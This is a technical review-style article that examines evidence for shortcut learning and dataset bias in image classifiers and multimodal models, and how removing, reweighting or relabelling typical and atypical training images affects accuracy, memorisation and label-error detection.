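| At least one white person | 55% | 44% | 90% |

Some photographs show both, so the shares in a column can add up to more than 100%.

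The 78% means little without the base rate. If 80% of all basketball photographs showed a Black person, a random sample would give a similar figure. Dividing by the actual base rate of 53% gives 78/53 = 1.47, so Black people appear about one and a half times as often in the prototypes as in the class. In the criticisms, the ratio is 20/53 = 0.38. For white people, the ratio is 0.80 in the prototypes and 1.64 in the criticisms.

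These ratios have a ceiling that depends on the base rate. With a base rate of 53%, even a set of prototypes that all showed a Black person would only reach 1.89. The odds ratio has no such ceiling, and it compares the two ends directly:

(0.78/0.22) / (0.20/0.80) = 3.55/0.25 ≈ 14

The odds that an image shows a Black person are therefore about 14 times as high among the prototypes as among the criticisms. For white people, the odds are about 11 times as high among the criticisms.

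### How many photographs, and from which set

The paper says that the counts come from "a reduced subset" of prototypes and criticisms but doesn't give its size. The uncertainty depends heavily on that number:

| Images at each end | Prototypes with a Black person | Criticisms with a Black person | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 16 | 1.8 to 143 |
| 50 | 39 | 10 | 14 | 5.4 to 37 |

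With ten images at each end, the difference between the ends is unlikely to be chance, but its size is very uncertain. The comparison with the base rate is even weaker evidence. Ten random images from a class with a base rate of 53% would include eight or more with a Black person 8% of the time. Fifty random images from that class would include 39 or more less than 0.1% of the time.

The four percentages probably come from small samples. The smallest that would produce them are nine prototypes and ten criticisms (7/9, 4/9, 2/10 and 9/10). Samples of 50 would fit equally well, but the paper's caption describes its example prototypes and criticisms as test images, and the paper tests on the ImageNet validation set, which has only 50 photographs per class. Few of those would qualify as prototypes, because most images lose their label within the ten steps.

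If the counts do come from the test images, they come from a different set than the base rates, which Stock and Cisse give for the training images. In a random set of 50 photographs, a share of 53% has a standard error of 7 points, so the share among the test images could easily be 60% or 65%. At 65%, the ratio for the prototypes would fall from 1.47 to 1.20. The odds ratio wouldn't change, because it doesn't use the base rate. Counting people in the 50 test photographs would take a few minutes and give the base rate for that set.

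The number of patterns the researchers looked for also matters, because some will appear by chance if they checked many. Stock and Cisse report that the model very often classifies pictures of Asian people dressed in red as "ping-pong ball", and that it often predicts "traffic light" for street lamps against a blue sky. They give no base rates for either. If skin colour made no difference, about 2% of comparisons with ten images at each end would still show a split at least as uneven as eight at one end and two at the other. Checking 100 combinations of class and property would therefore produce about two such splits by chance.

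### Pairs of photographs from the Internet

Stock and Cisse also tested the ImageNet classifier ResNet-101 on new images. They collected pairs of similar photographs from the Internet in which the main visible difference was the people's skin colour. The network gave the label "basketball" to every picture showing a Black person and a different label to the other picture in each pair.

Comparing pairs gives better evidence than the ranking, because it doesn't depend on how the score works or on who happens to appear in ImageNet's basketball photographs. How much better depends on the number of pairs, which the text doesn't give. If skin colour had no effect, each pair with two different labels would be equally likely to support or contradict the hypothesis. The chance that all of them would support it is 6% for four pairs and 0.1% for ten.

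That calculation assumes the researchers chose the pairs before they saw the predictions. If they kept looking until they found pairs with different labels, the result would be much less surprising. Pairs of real photographs also differ in unintended ways, such as clothes, lighting, pose, the size of the ball and how much of the court is visible.

Clothing is a plausible explanation for the pattern. The paper also shows which parts of one correctly classified photograph mattered most to the network. The main text names the jersey and the player's skin colour, while the caption lists the writing on the jersey, followed by the ball. If Black players appear more often in photographs of professional games, and white players more often in school gyms and driveways, a network that relies on printed jerseys would produce much the same ranking.

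Labels are a crude measure of the effect, too. Suppose "basketball" has a logit of 8.1 and "volleyball" 8.0. Lowering the first by 0.2 flips the label, though the score has hardly changed. Comparing the basketball logits within each pair would show the size of the effect. With 40 pairs, an average difference of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 2, the 95% interval would run from about 0.2 to 1.4.

### How a balanced class can produce a bias

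A classifier can associate basketball with Black people even when about as many of its basketball photographs show white people. Stock and Cisse suggest that the reason is the makeup of the other classes. If Black people appear less often in those classes, their presence in a photograph helps distinguish basketball from the other classes.

For example, suppose the only other class is "volleyball", with as many photographs as basketball, and that 10% of them show a Black person and 60% a white person. Basketball would then account for 53/(53 + 10) = 84% of the photographs with a Black person and 55/(55 + 60) = 48% of those with a white person. Training rewards a network for using any such difference, so the network could learn to treat a Black person as evidence for basketball and a white person as almost no evidence either way.

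Stock and Cisse did not count people in the other classes. The closest available count is in *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019), which covers 139 categories of people, such as "rapper", in the wider ImageNet collection. Annotators looked at 100 images from each category. They recorded dark skin in 6.2% of the labels for the average category and 34.5% of those for "basketball player". This makes the hypothesis plausible, but most of the 1,000 classes used to train classifiers are animals and objects, not kinds of people. Testing the hypothesis requires a similar count for the classes that compete with basketball, such as other ball games.

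Later work has sometimes presented the case as more settled than it is. *Women Also Snowboard* (Hendricks, Burns and colleagues, 2018), a paper on image captions, states as a finding that models learn to recognise basketball by the presence of a Black person. It suggests the make-up of the whole dataset as one explanation but gives no new counts. It also concludes from this that perfectly balancing a dataset isn't feasible, because every combination of things that appear together would have to be balanced.

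### Four explanations and the tests that separate them

Any pattern at the top of a ranking has at least four possible explanations. Each predicts a different result when one recounts the images, changes the score, changes the model or changes the images:

| Explanation | For the basketball ranking | Most useful test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make-up of the class | Most basketball photographs show a Black person anyway | Recount the images in the same set as the ranked ones | The share at the top is close to the base rate |
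| Make-up of other classes | Black people are rare in the classes that compete with basketball | Recount those classes, then try a second model trained on the same data | The property is rarer there, and both models respond to it |
| Shortcut in the model | The network uses skin colour to recognise basketball | Matched or edited images | The logit changes when only skin colour changes |
| Artefact of the score | Counting steps favours some kinds of photograph regardless of their content | Rank the same images with a second score | The pattern disappears |

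The explanations can overlap, because the make-up of other classes can cause a shortcut (a feature that predicts the label but isn't part of the label's meaning). Evidence for one explanation therefore isn't evidence against the other. Testing the cause directly requires changing the training images and retraining the network.

Of the four, the first has the least support here, since the shares at the two ends of the ranking lie on opposite sides of the base rate. The last has not been ruled out. A fixed change to the pixels is larger relative to the contrast in a dull picture than in a vivid one, so photographs taken in dim gyms might lose their label in fewer steps for reasons unrelated to who is in them. Stock and Cisse also had two other scores, MMD-critic and probability, but report the shares of Black and white people only for the step count. It would take little work to rank the same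 photographs by the lead in logits and check whether the shares change.

If a second model shows the same pattern, that rules out only the first model's random starting weights as the cause. Two models trained on the same photographs can learn the same shortcut. They can also rank similar images at the top without having learned one, because of how the photographs were taken. You can tell these two cases apart only from the images.

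### Editing the images

Editing a photograph comes closer to changing one thing at a time than comparing a matched pair does. In the basketball case, one could make four versions of each picture, combining lighter or darker skin with a printed jersey or a plain shirt. If darker skin adds 0.5 to the basketball logit and the jersey adds 3, the classifier responds to both, but the jersey explains most of what looked like an effect of skin colour. Editing in both directions, from lighter to darker skin and from darker to lighter, guards against mistaking a drop in score caused by the editing itself for an effect of skin colour.

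Changing only one feature of an image can be difficult because features depend on one another. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020) therefore generated edited faces with a causal model that specifies which features should change when another does. They used these faces to test a standard classifier trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and found it biased with respect to skin and hair colour.

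People in their study could not tell the edited faces from faces that the system had only reconstructed. That suggests a control for any edited-image test. Generators leave small traces in a picture, so it is fairer to compare the edited image with an unedited one that has gone through the same generator than with the original photograph.

An algorithm can also choose the edit. A counterfactual explainer searches for a small, realistic change that flips the classifier's label, and a person then checks what changed. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives an example with faces labelled "not smiling". A sound counterfactual changes the mouth, while a suspicious one leaves the mouth as it was and makes a watermark more opaque, which suggests that the classifier uses the watermark. This method can reveal a shortcut that nobody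 had thought to test, but one such image only justifies further testing.

A more drastic edit is to remove the object. In *Corner Cases* (2025), researchers erased the labelled objects from ImageNet photographs, filled the gaps with generated background and measured how often classifiers still gave the original label. Accuracy on the erased images was higher for classes whose objects tend to be small or off-centre. A basketball in a photograph of a game is usually both, so it would not be surprising if a classifier relied on the surroundings for that class.

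The AI agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* automates the whole sequence. It retrieves the highest-scoring images, proposes an explanation, and edits or generates pictures to test it. It then generates one set of pictures with the suspected attribute and one without, and starts again if the model's scores for the two sets are too close. In one run, the agent first concluded that a model recognised teddy bears in educational settings. The scores for the new pictures contradicted this, as the highest were for pictures of a child interacting with the bear.

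The paper tests the agent on 130 models with planted dependencies, so its answers can be checked. The agent's conclusions improved from round to round, and most runs stopped after two to four rounds. In existing models, the agent found that CLIP, which matches pictures to text, recognises teachers partly by their classrooms, and that a YOLOv8 detector for self-driving cars relies on crosswalks to find pedestrians.

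### Bird feeders without hummingbirds

The largest set of confirmed shortcuts in ImageNet came from real photographs instead of edited ones. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, object that covering an object with a mask can leave its outline visible, while covering it with a box can hide much of the picture. They looked for photographs that contain the suspected shortcut but not the object:

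1. For each training image in a class, calculate the contributions of the last layer's activations to the class's logit.
2. Find the main directions in which these contributions vary within the class.
3. For each of ten directions per class, look at the five top-ranked training images, a map of the parts that raise the score, and a picture generated to score high in that direction.
4. If all three mainly show something other than the object, mark the direction as a suspected shortcut.
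5. Sort new photographs by the same score, keep those without the object, and check whether classifiers still give them the class label.

One person went through all 1,000 classes in about 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, 322 suspected shortcuts in 233 classes remained. The second direction for "hummingbird" corresponded to a bird feeder, which is visible in 15% of the training images for that class. A shortcut can therefore be strong even if it is uncommon in its class, as long as it is rare in other classes.

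For the last step, Neuhaus and colleagues sorted nine million photographs from the OpenImages collection. For each class they report in detail, they examined the top 625 photographs that their main classifier assigned to it. Between 77 (for hummingbird) and 179 (for freight car) of these didn't show the object, but all four classifiers they tried still gave them its label. The classifiers labeled graffiti "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves "koala".

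The make-up of the class can't explain these labels, since the photographs don't belong to it. But a classifier with 1,000 labels has to choose one, and there may be no right one for an empty bird feeder. The photographs of bees on a feeder are stronger evidence, because "bee" is an ImageNet class and the classifiers still chose "hummingbird".

Neuhaus and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. In a class extension, such as the empty feeder, the classifier applies a label to things that belong to none of its classes. Ordinary test accuracy can't reveal this. The second kind occurs when two classes share a feature. Water jets appear in photographs of both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, so the classifier labels many fountains "fireboat".

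To compare classifiers, they chose 100 shortcuts and collected 75 photographs for each, a dataset they call Spurious ImageNet. They then measured how often a real photograph of the object gets a higher probability than a photograph with only the shortcut (the AUC). A classifier that ignores the shortcuts should score close to 1:

| Classifier | Training data | Average AUC | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
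| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Larger ImageNet first | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| BEiT-L/16 | Larger ImageNet first | 0.921 | 0.927 |

The robust ResNet-50, which was trained to resist small pixel changes, was used to find the shortcuts. It gave a shortcut photograph the higher probability 37% of the time. Its AUC might be unfairly low, because it was also one of the four classifiers used to select the photographs, and each photograph had to fool at least two of them. But a second robust ResNet-50 that wasn't used in the selection had an AUC of 0.651, so selection probably accounts for little of the problem.

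The researchers searched for photographs that classifiers get wrong, so the scores on them don't show how often such mistakes happen in ordinary use.

The last column comes from a correction called SpuFix, which removes the shortcut's positive contribution from the logit. For the robust ResNet-50, this lowered accuracy on ordinary test images by 0.6 points. Some of that accuracy was arguably not worth keeping, because in classes such as "puck" the object is often outside the cropped picture, and the classifier had been getting the label right from the surroundings.

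### Switching off a feature

SpuFix tests the classifier by changing the network's calculation rather than the image. If removing one feature's contribution makes the wrong label disappear, that feature was helping to produce the label. This method avoids unnatural images, though the activations it creates may be just as unnatural for the network.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applies this idea to seven ImageNet classes with known shortcuts. For each class, the researchers traced the features behind the label of one image and found the shortcut among them. They then switched off that feature for other images too. This reduced the model's reliance on the shortcut nearly as much as SpuFix did, with little loss of accuracy. A feature found in one image therefore also mattered in others.

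Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, search for shortcuts without needing a person to name them first. They train a second network to express a transformer's calculations as sparse features, then use its weights to measure how strongly each feature drives the others. To check these links, they replace the ten most important features for each of 50 ImageNet classes with their average values. CLIP's accuracy fell from 60% to 22%, compared with 66% when they replaced random features. The drop confirms that the links matter to the predictions, but it doesn't show which features are shortcuts, because replacing a legitimate feature, such as wings for a bird, would also lower accuracy.

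### The same shortcut in 89 models

Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, ran the second-model test on a large scale. They had people mark which of a robust network's features respond to something other than the object, such as water for "otter", and found 630 such features in 357 ImageNet classes. They then put the activations of these features on a common scale and ranked each class's images by the average. For 89 models, they compared accuracy on the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked validation images in each class.

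All the models did worse on the low-ranked images, by 10 to 30 points. Models also tended to have large gaps in the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69 between models. The variance of the gaps was 3.1 times as large across classes as across models. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model's training data affects its biases far more than the way it is trained.

The conclusion is plausible, but the correlation probably overstates the agreement, because every model's gaps come from the same twenty images per class. If a class's ten lowest-ranked images happen to include several tiny or half-hidden otters, all 89 models will show a large gap for that class, whether or not they rely on water. One could check this by splitting each set of ten in half and correlating one model's gaps on the first half with another model's gaps on the second.

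In 15.7% of the classes, the gap was negative, meaning that accuracy was lower on the high-ranked images. Accuracy on "car wheel" was 54.2 points lower for the images with the most car body around the wheel, because the models tended to predict a car instead. Car bodies are a shortcut for recognizing "car wheel", but they are also part of what defines other classes. In the five classes with the most negative gaps, 80% of the high-ranked images contained objects from more than one class, compared with 8% of the low-ranked ones. The labels of the high-ranked images were therefore often debatable, so low accuracy on them reflects problems with the labels as much as with the models.

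Wang and colleagues also ranked CelebA portraits by features that a hair-colour classifier uses. The top images for a feature that counted towards brown hair all showed people of apparently similar race, and the bottom images showed the opposite. They infer that the classifier may fail for people with brown skin and blond hair. This is the same kind of evidence as the basketball ranking and needs a similar follow-up, using matched or edited faces.

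### Models that answer questions about pictures

Recent studies look for similar shortcuts in multimodal language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in words. In *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 lists up to 32 things that often appear with an object. For each one, a detector ranks photographs by how clearly it appears. The researchers ask a model whether it sees the object in the 50 or 100 photographs at each end of the ranking. Llama-3.2 recognised 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes but 83% of those in unusual places such as warehouses. Among pictures without a hydrant, it reported one seven times as often in street scenes as in random pictures.

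Across the five models Hosseini and colleagues tested, the largest accuracy gap for each object averaged 6.7 to 17.7 points on 100 ImageNet classes. Picking the largest of many gaps inflates this average. If a model is right 90% of the time whatever the surroundings, the gap between two sets of 50 photographs has a standard error of 6 points, and the largest of 20 unrelated gaps would average about 11 points. Hosseini and colleagues report that their gaps are statistically significant compared with a random baseline, so the effect is real, but its size is uncertain. Choosing the cue on half of the photographs and measuring the gap on the other half would remove this inflation.

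Their results for absent objects are harder to attribute to chance. The models reported an object that wasn't there in 5.2% to 18.8% of the photographs with the strongest cue, compared with 0.2% to 1.9% of those without it.

They also edited photographs by deleting the patches that contained the object. On a set chosen for its strong cues, Qwen2-VL still reported the object in 50.2% of the edited pictures with the cue and 37.2% of those without it. It reported the object in only 6.6% of completely black images. The cue accounts for the 13-point difference between pictures with and without it. Much of the remaining 37.2% could come from other parts of the scene or from the shape of the missing patches.

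*DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) extends Spurious ImageNet's search for photographs without the object to these models. It generates pictures in which a model reports an object that a separate detector can't find, then uses them to search billions of web images for similar real photographs that mislead the model in the same way. For 380 objects and three models, it found more than 950,000 photographs in over 19,000 groups. One model reported a dam in pictures of waterfalls, which is an understandable mistake, but also in pictures of cartoon frogs and a park bench.

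A person checked ten photographs per object for one of the models. The object was in fact present in 5.2% of them, and another 7.8% were ambiguous, so most of the errors were genuine.

The photographs misled other models much less reliably, fooling the most susceptible model 60% of the time on average and the least susceptible 11%. Three versions of LLaVA-NeXT that differ only in their language model were fooled by 49%, 31% and 26% of one set of photographs. Part of this difference comes from a general tendency to answer yes, since the version that made the most mistakes also recognised the most objects that were present. Even so, a shortcut found in one of these models may be weak or absent in another, so each model needs its own test.

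## Retraining without the typical or atypical images

Editing a photograph can show what a classifier responds to, but not which training images it learned this from. An image's high rank doesn't show that the classifier learned from it, because a photograph that the classifier has never trained on can also rank first.

The direct test is to remove images and train again:

1. Train several models on the full training set.
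2. Remove the images in question and train the same number of models on the rest.
3. Put them back, remove an equal number of random images from the same classes, and train again.
4. Compare all three groups of models on the same test images.

The third step is needed because a smaller training set usually lowers accuracy, whichever images are missing.

An image's effect also depends on which other images remain. If a class has 200 nearly identical photographs of white pillows, removing one changes almost nothing, because the other 199 show the same features. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) points out that scoring images one at a time and picking the highest-scoring ones ignores how the images interact. Each white pillow could score near zero even if the group mattered a great deal.

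### Removing one image

Carlini and colleagues trained many MNIST models, each with a single training image left out. They found no statistically significant change in the predictions for individual test images.

A single image may still matter, but its effect can be hard to detect because retraining also changes predictions by chance. If models get a test image right half the time, detecting a 15-point change at two standard errors takes about 90 models trained with a given image and 90 without it. Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 models on random subsets of MNIST and found 35 pairs in which one training image clearly affected predictions on one test image. These pairs involved only 33 of the 10,000 test images.

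Estimates can replace some of the retraining. *MAGIC* (2025) introduces a method that predicts how a particular trained model would have behaved with different training data. Its predictions matched actual retraining almost perfectly, including on vision tasks. However, the deletions in that test were random, and removing one end of a ranking is a more drastic change.

### Training on slices of the ranking

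Carlini and colleagues also ranked each training set by distance to the decision boundary and trained models on slices of 5,000 consecutive images from various points in the ranking. In a second experiment, they started from one end of the ranking and added more and more images.

| Dataset | Most useful 5,000 images | When atypical images become more useful |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | The least typical (nearly 99% accuracy) | At every size |
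| Fashion-MNIST | Neither extreme | Above about 10,000 images |
| CIFAR-10 | Those starting at the 60th percentile (77% accuracy) | Above about 20,000 images |

The 60th percentile is slightly more typical than the median. Carlini and colleagues suggest that the most useful images are difficult but not impossibly so. Almost all of MNIST is easy, so even its least typical digits are clear enough to learn from. In the other two datasets, many of the least typical images are ambiguous or mislabelled. About 10% of the 5,000 least typical images were memorised exceptions, and mislabelling 10% of any slice lowered accuracy by about 10%.

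The mix of classes in each slice may also have affected the results. Carlini and colleagues ranked each dataset as a whole, not class by class, and some classes are concentrated at one end. In their ranking by holdout retraining, which closely matches the ranking by boundary distance, the typical end of Fashion-MNIST has almost no shirts. A model that trains on no shirts gets every shirt in the test set wrong, which lowers its accuracy by 10 points in a dataset with ten equal classes. Taking the same number of images from each class would show how much of the difference between slices is due to typicality.

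The second experiment shows why neither typical nor atypical images are always the better ones to keep. A model with few training images needs typical ones to learn what each class looks like. When it has more, additional typical images mostly repeat what it has learned, while atypical ones add new information. Models trained only on typical images still did extremely well on typical test images. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, they also withstood pixel changes about twice as large as models trained on atypical images did.

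### Removing the memorised images

Feldman and Zhang removed the ImageNet training images that networks had to memorise, defined as those with memorisation scores of at least 0.3. This took out about 32% of the training set and lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of random images. The memorised images included outliers and mislabelled examples, but as a group they were still more useful than random ones.

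A second experiment was more precise. In CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang had found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image clearly helped with a test image of the same class. They removed all the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the training set, and trained 100 new models:

| Test images | Full training set | Without the memorised images |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 76.06% | 73.52% |
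| The 888 in the pairs | 72.14% | 45.38% |

The 888 test images account for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost. Accuracy on the other 9,112 fell by only about 0.2 points, so the memorised training images helped almost only with the test images that resembled them.

This is strong evidence that atypical images can be useful, but part of the benefit may come from a flaw in the dataset. CIFAR-100 has many near-duplicates, and a network that memorises one photograph will recognise a near-copy in the test set. Nearly all the pairs with an influence above 0.4 were near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, but they made up less than a fifth of the pairs Feldman and Zhang found. Repeating the removal with only the weaker pairs would show how much memorisation helps with images that are merely similar.

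Preventing memorisation altogether affects small classes most. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports a test on ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet in which some classes have very few training images. With memorisation blocked, the network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images. Accuracy on larger classes sometimes rose.

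### Which images teach a concept

Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, investigated whether a network learns a concept such as "snake" from particular photographs or from a little evidence in each of thousands. They used two concepts: snakes, which cover 17 ImageNet classes, and places where fine detail meets a smooth area, such as fur against a plain background.

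They trained 20 networks on a tenth of ImageNet and fitted a probe for each concept at a chosen layer. They then used TRAK, a method that estimates how much a training image x affected a model's output for another image v. Averaging over the validation images gives each training image a score for the concept:

τ_c(x) = average over v of τ(v, x)

In the deeper layers, the highest-scoring images for "snake" showed whole snakes. In an earlier layer, they showed textures like those of snakes.

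Next, Konz and colleagues removed the 100, 1,000 or 10,000 highest-scoring images, retrained the networks and fitted new probes. The probes' accuracy did not change for either concept, even when 10,000 images, about 8% of the training set, were removed. The researchers conclude that the networks learn a concept from many examples, none of which is essential. This fits the scores, which were similar for most images. If 2,000 photographs contribute similar amounts, removing the top 100 removes only slightly more than 5% of the evidence.

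However, accuracy could have stayed the same for other reasons. If TRAK ranked the images badly, removing the top ones would have been much like removing random ones. The probes also trained on the same concept pictures as before, including snakes, so they could have succeeded by using features that the retrained networks learned from lizards, ropes or fish scales. Removing every snake photograph from the networks' training set would test both possibilities.

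The validation sets were also small, with 170 pictures for snakes and 20 for the other concept. Each of those 20 pictures accounts for 5 points of accuracy, so the second test could have missed a moderate effect.

A later study of gorillas found that pictures can contribute strongly to a concept direction without being necessary for it. In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) fitted probes for sex to a network trained to recognise individual gorillas, and measured how much each training picture contributed to the probe's direction. Pictures of blackbacks, which are maturing males that can look like adult females, were four times as common among the main contributors as in the dataset. Yet removing any one gorilla's pictures and refitting the probe changed its AUC by at most 0.016, and removing some of the main contributors improved it.

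The atypical images therefore shaped the direction most, but no single gorilla was essential. Nolting and colleagues removed one gorilla at a time, and the training set included five blackbacks. Removing all five at once could have a larger effect, as could removing all 200 white pillows.

### Weighting images instead of removing them

A gentler option is to keep every image but let some count more in training. Saleh and colleagues tried this with AlexNet on six classes, including cars, chairs and boats. They measured typicality with a separate model that learns where typical images lie in a space of visual features. They then multiplied each image's loss by a weight τ:

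L = Σ τ(x) max(0, 1 − φ(x))

Here φ is the logit of the image's own class minus the highest logit of any other class. An image with φ = 0.4 has a loss of 0.6, and a weight of 2 raises this to 1.2. An image with φ = 3 has a loss of zero whatever its weight. So even a large weight on typical images has no effect on those the network already classifies easily.

One set of weights favoured typical images and another favoured atypical ones. A third favoured both extremes, using α(T − μ)⁴ + β, where T is an image's typicality and μ is the average. These are the accuracies after ten passes through the data:

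| Weights | Atypical test images | Typical test images |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 65.18% | 83.51% |
| Random | 66.45% | 83.84% |
| Higher for typical images | 68.58% | 79.90% |
| Higher for atypical images | 70.65% | 84.07% |
| Higher for both extremes | 71.52% | 83.45% |
| Higher for memorable images | 68.33% | 83.96% |

Favouring both extremes gave the highest accuracy on atypical images and barely reduced it on typical ones. It also did best on atypical images when Saleh and colleagues used a different training set, raising accuracy from 48.40% to 56.39%.

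The reason for the gain is less clear. Favouring typical images in training improved results on atypical test images, but so did favouring atypical ones. In the first training set, weighting images by how memorable they are helped about as much as weighting them by typicality. Saleh and colleagues also compared more than a dozen settings on the same test images without reporting how much results vary between runs, so the best figure is probably somewhat too high.

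### Recent work on pruning

Work on data pruning, which removes training images to save computation or improve accuracy, has clarified Carlini and colleagues' mixed results. In *Data Pruning*, Freese and Theunissen (2026) ranked images by two measures of difficulty, including EL2N, and removed the easiest first. They could remove about 90% of MNIST and 40% of CIFAR-10 with almost no loss of accuracy. But much of this was due to redundancy in the datasets rather than the choice of images, since removing 40% of CIFAR-10 at random gave accuracy only about 2 points lower.

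When very few images remained, training on a random selection or on the easiest images worked better than training on the most difficult ones. A small training set apparently needs a mixture.

Wrong labels can reverse the best order for removing images. Freese and Theunissen gave 30% of the training images random labels and again removed the easiest images first, and accuracy collapsed. Wrongly labelled images are difficult to fit, so most of them stayed in the training set. If all of them were at the difficult end, removing the easiest half would raise their share from 30% to 60%. Removing the most difficult images first solved the problem, and with EL2N it worked about as well on MNIST and CIFAR-10 as removing exactly the wrongly labelled images. Real labelling errors are harder to find than random ones, so the method probably works less well on ordinary datasets.

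Typical images alone are also enough in some theoretical cases. *Asymptotic Theory of Iterated Empirical Risk Minimization, with Applications to Active Learning* (2026) analyses a simple classifier for two overlapping clouds of points. Training only on points far from the boundary can work better than training on all of them, because those points show most clearly where the centres of the clouds are. Real classes with many subgroups don't have such a simple shape.

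If the aim is only to save computation, it may not be necessary to discard any images permanently. *RCAP* (2026) compares several methods on CIFAR-10, where training on all the images gives 95.4% accuracy. With 90% of the images left out, a fixed selection spread over all levels of difficulty reached 81.2%, repeatedly drawing new random subsets during training reached about 89%, and the best method reached 91.8%. With repeated draws, a rare image left out of one subset can still appear in a later one.

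### Groups that the average hides

Pruning can also make a shortcut stronger. In Waterbirds, a dataset made to study shortcuts, 95% of the waterbird training images have water in the background and 95% of the landbird training images have land. Images that follow this pattern are easy to classify, so keeping only the easiest images tends to remove the exceptions.

Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, measured the effect on ten datasets with known shortcuts. They kept 40% of each and recorded accuracy on the group where the classifier did worst, such as waterbirds on land:

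| Images kept, by EL2N | Waterbirds | Hair colour in CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 30.2% | 79.0% |
| Random | 58.2% | 58.9% |
| Most difficult | 74.6% | 38.3% |
| Random, with groups balanced | 83.3% | 71.1% |

Eight of the ten datasets contain images. In seven of these, keeping the most difficult images worked better than keeping the easiest, and CelebA was the exception. Someone who doesn't know the groups therefore can't rely on either end of the ranking to protect those groups.

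Very small selections are especially misleading. Dharmasiri and colleagues found that training on only the easiest images often gave high average accuracy but lower accuracy on the worst group than training on random images did. Training on only the hardest images also failed at small sizes, even though it balanced the groups better. Some of those images were probably mislabelled or too unusual to learn from.

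### How many atypical images have wrong labels

The least typical images are a good place to look for label errors, but deleting all of them would also remove many correct labels. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared the predictions of 66 classifiers with a complete relabelling of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. All 66 disagreed with the original label on 1,892 images. Among those that the human annotators could decide:

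- 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole set.
- 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects.
- 11% had a correct label, showed one labelled object and were truly hard.

Ranking the images by the classifiers' average probability for the label gave a similar result, with wrong labels on 58% of the same number of lowest-ranked images. Deleting the 1,892 images would therefore discard hundreds of correct labels. It would also leave most of the wrong labels in the set, because only about a fifth of them are on these images.

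Errors among training images are harder to find, because a network eventually fits them. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained networks until the networks predicted 99% to 100% of the wrong labels. On a version of CIFAR-10 in which people had mislabelled about 40% of the images, the loss then separated wrong from right labels with an AUC of only 0.73 to 0.76.

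Li and colleagues use the gradient g instead, which lists how the image's loss changes with each weight. As the network fits a label, the probability p of that label rises and the whole gradient shrinks in proportion to 1 − p. Dividing by the total removes this effect:

q = |g| / Σ|g|

For example, gradients of (0.6, 0.2) and (0.006, 0.002) both give (0.75, 0.25). The method compares this pattern with the average pattern of each class. It then recalculates the pattern using the closest other class as the label and flags the image if the new label fits better.

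This raised the AUC to between 0.94 and 0.96. The method found 31% to 72% of the wrong labels, and at least 94% of the images it flagged were mislabeled. Retraining without the flagged images improved accuracy in all 22 noisy settings, by 11.5 points on average. Removing random images did not produce the same improvement. Some of these settings had up to 60% wrong labels, so gains should be smaller on datasets with fewer errors.

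Cleaning the training data can also make no visible difference. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) describes a dataset of 870,514 apps in which three detectors agreed on 7,598 suspected errors. Neither removing these apps nor reversing their labels improved the model. These apps made up less than 1% of the data, and the test set probably contained the same kinds of error, so a better model's correct predictions could still be counted as wrong. The same can happen with images, which is a good reason to correct the test labels first.

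### What to delete, relabel or keep

A low rank is a reason to look at an image, and what the person sees should decide what happens to it:

| What the person finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| The label is wrong and another class clearly fits | Relabel it |
| No class fits, or nobody can tell what it shows | Delete it |
| The label is right but other classes also fit | Keep it and record the other labels |
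| The label is right and the image is unusual | Keep it and look for more like it |
| It is a near-duplicate of another training image | Keep one copy, unless the copies are meant to add weight |
| It is a near-duplicate of a test image | Remove it from one of the two sets |
| It is typical but contains a shortcut | Keep it and add images without the shortcut |

Relabelling should not be automatic. Li and colleagues' method proposed the correct label for a median of 73% of the wrongly labelled images. Suppose it flags 1,000 images, 940 of them wrongly labelled, and the same 73% applies. Accepting every proposal would correct about 690 labels, leave about 250 wrong and replace the 60 correct labels with wrong ones. Deleting all 1,000 images would lose the 60 that were correctly labelled, but having a person check the flagged images first could save most of those 60.

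The 60 may not be a random sample, because an unusual image can resemble another class more than its own. Correctly labelled images from rare subgroups are therefore the most likely to be flagged wrongly. Feldman and Zhang note that a useful rare image can be statistically indistinguishable from an outlier or an error when it is the only one of its kind. *APEX* (2026) cites evidence that rare valid images and noisy ones behave differently during training, which could help tell them apart when a subgroup has several members, but for a single strange photograph a person's judgement is safer than a score.

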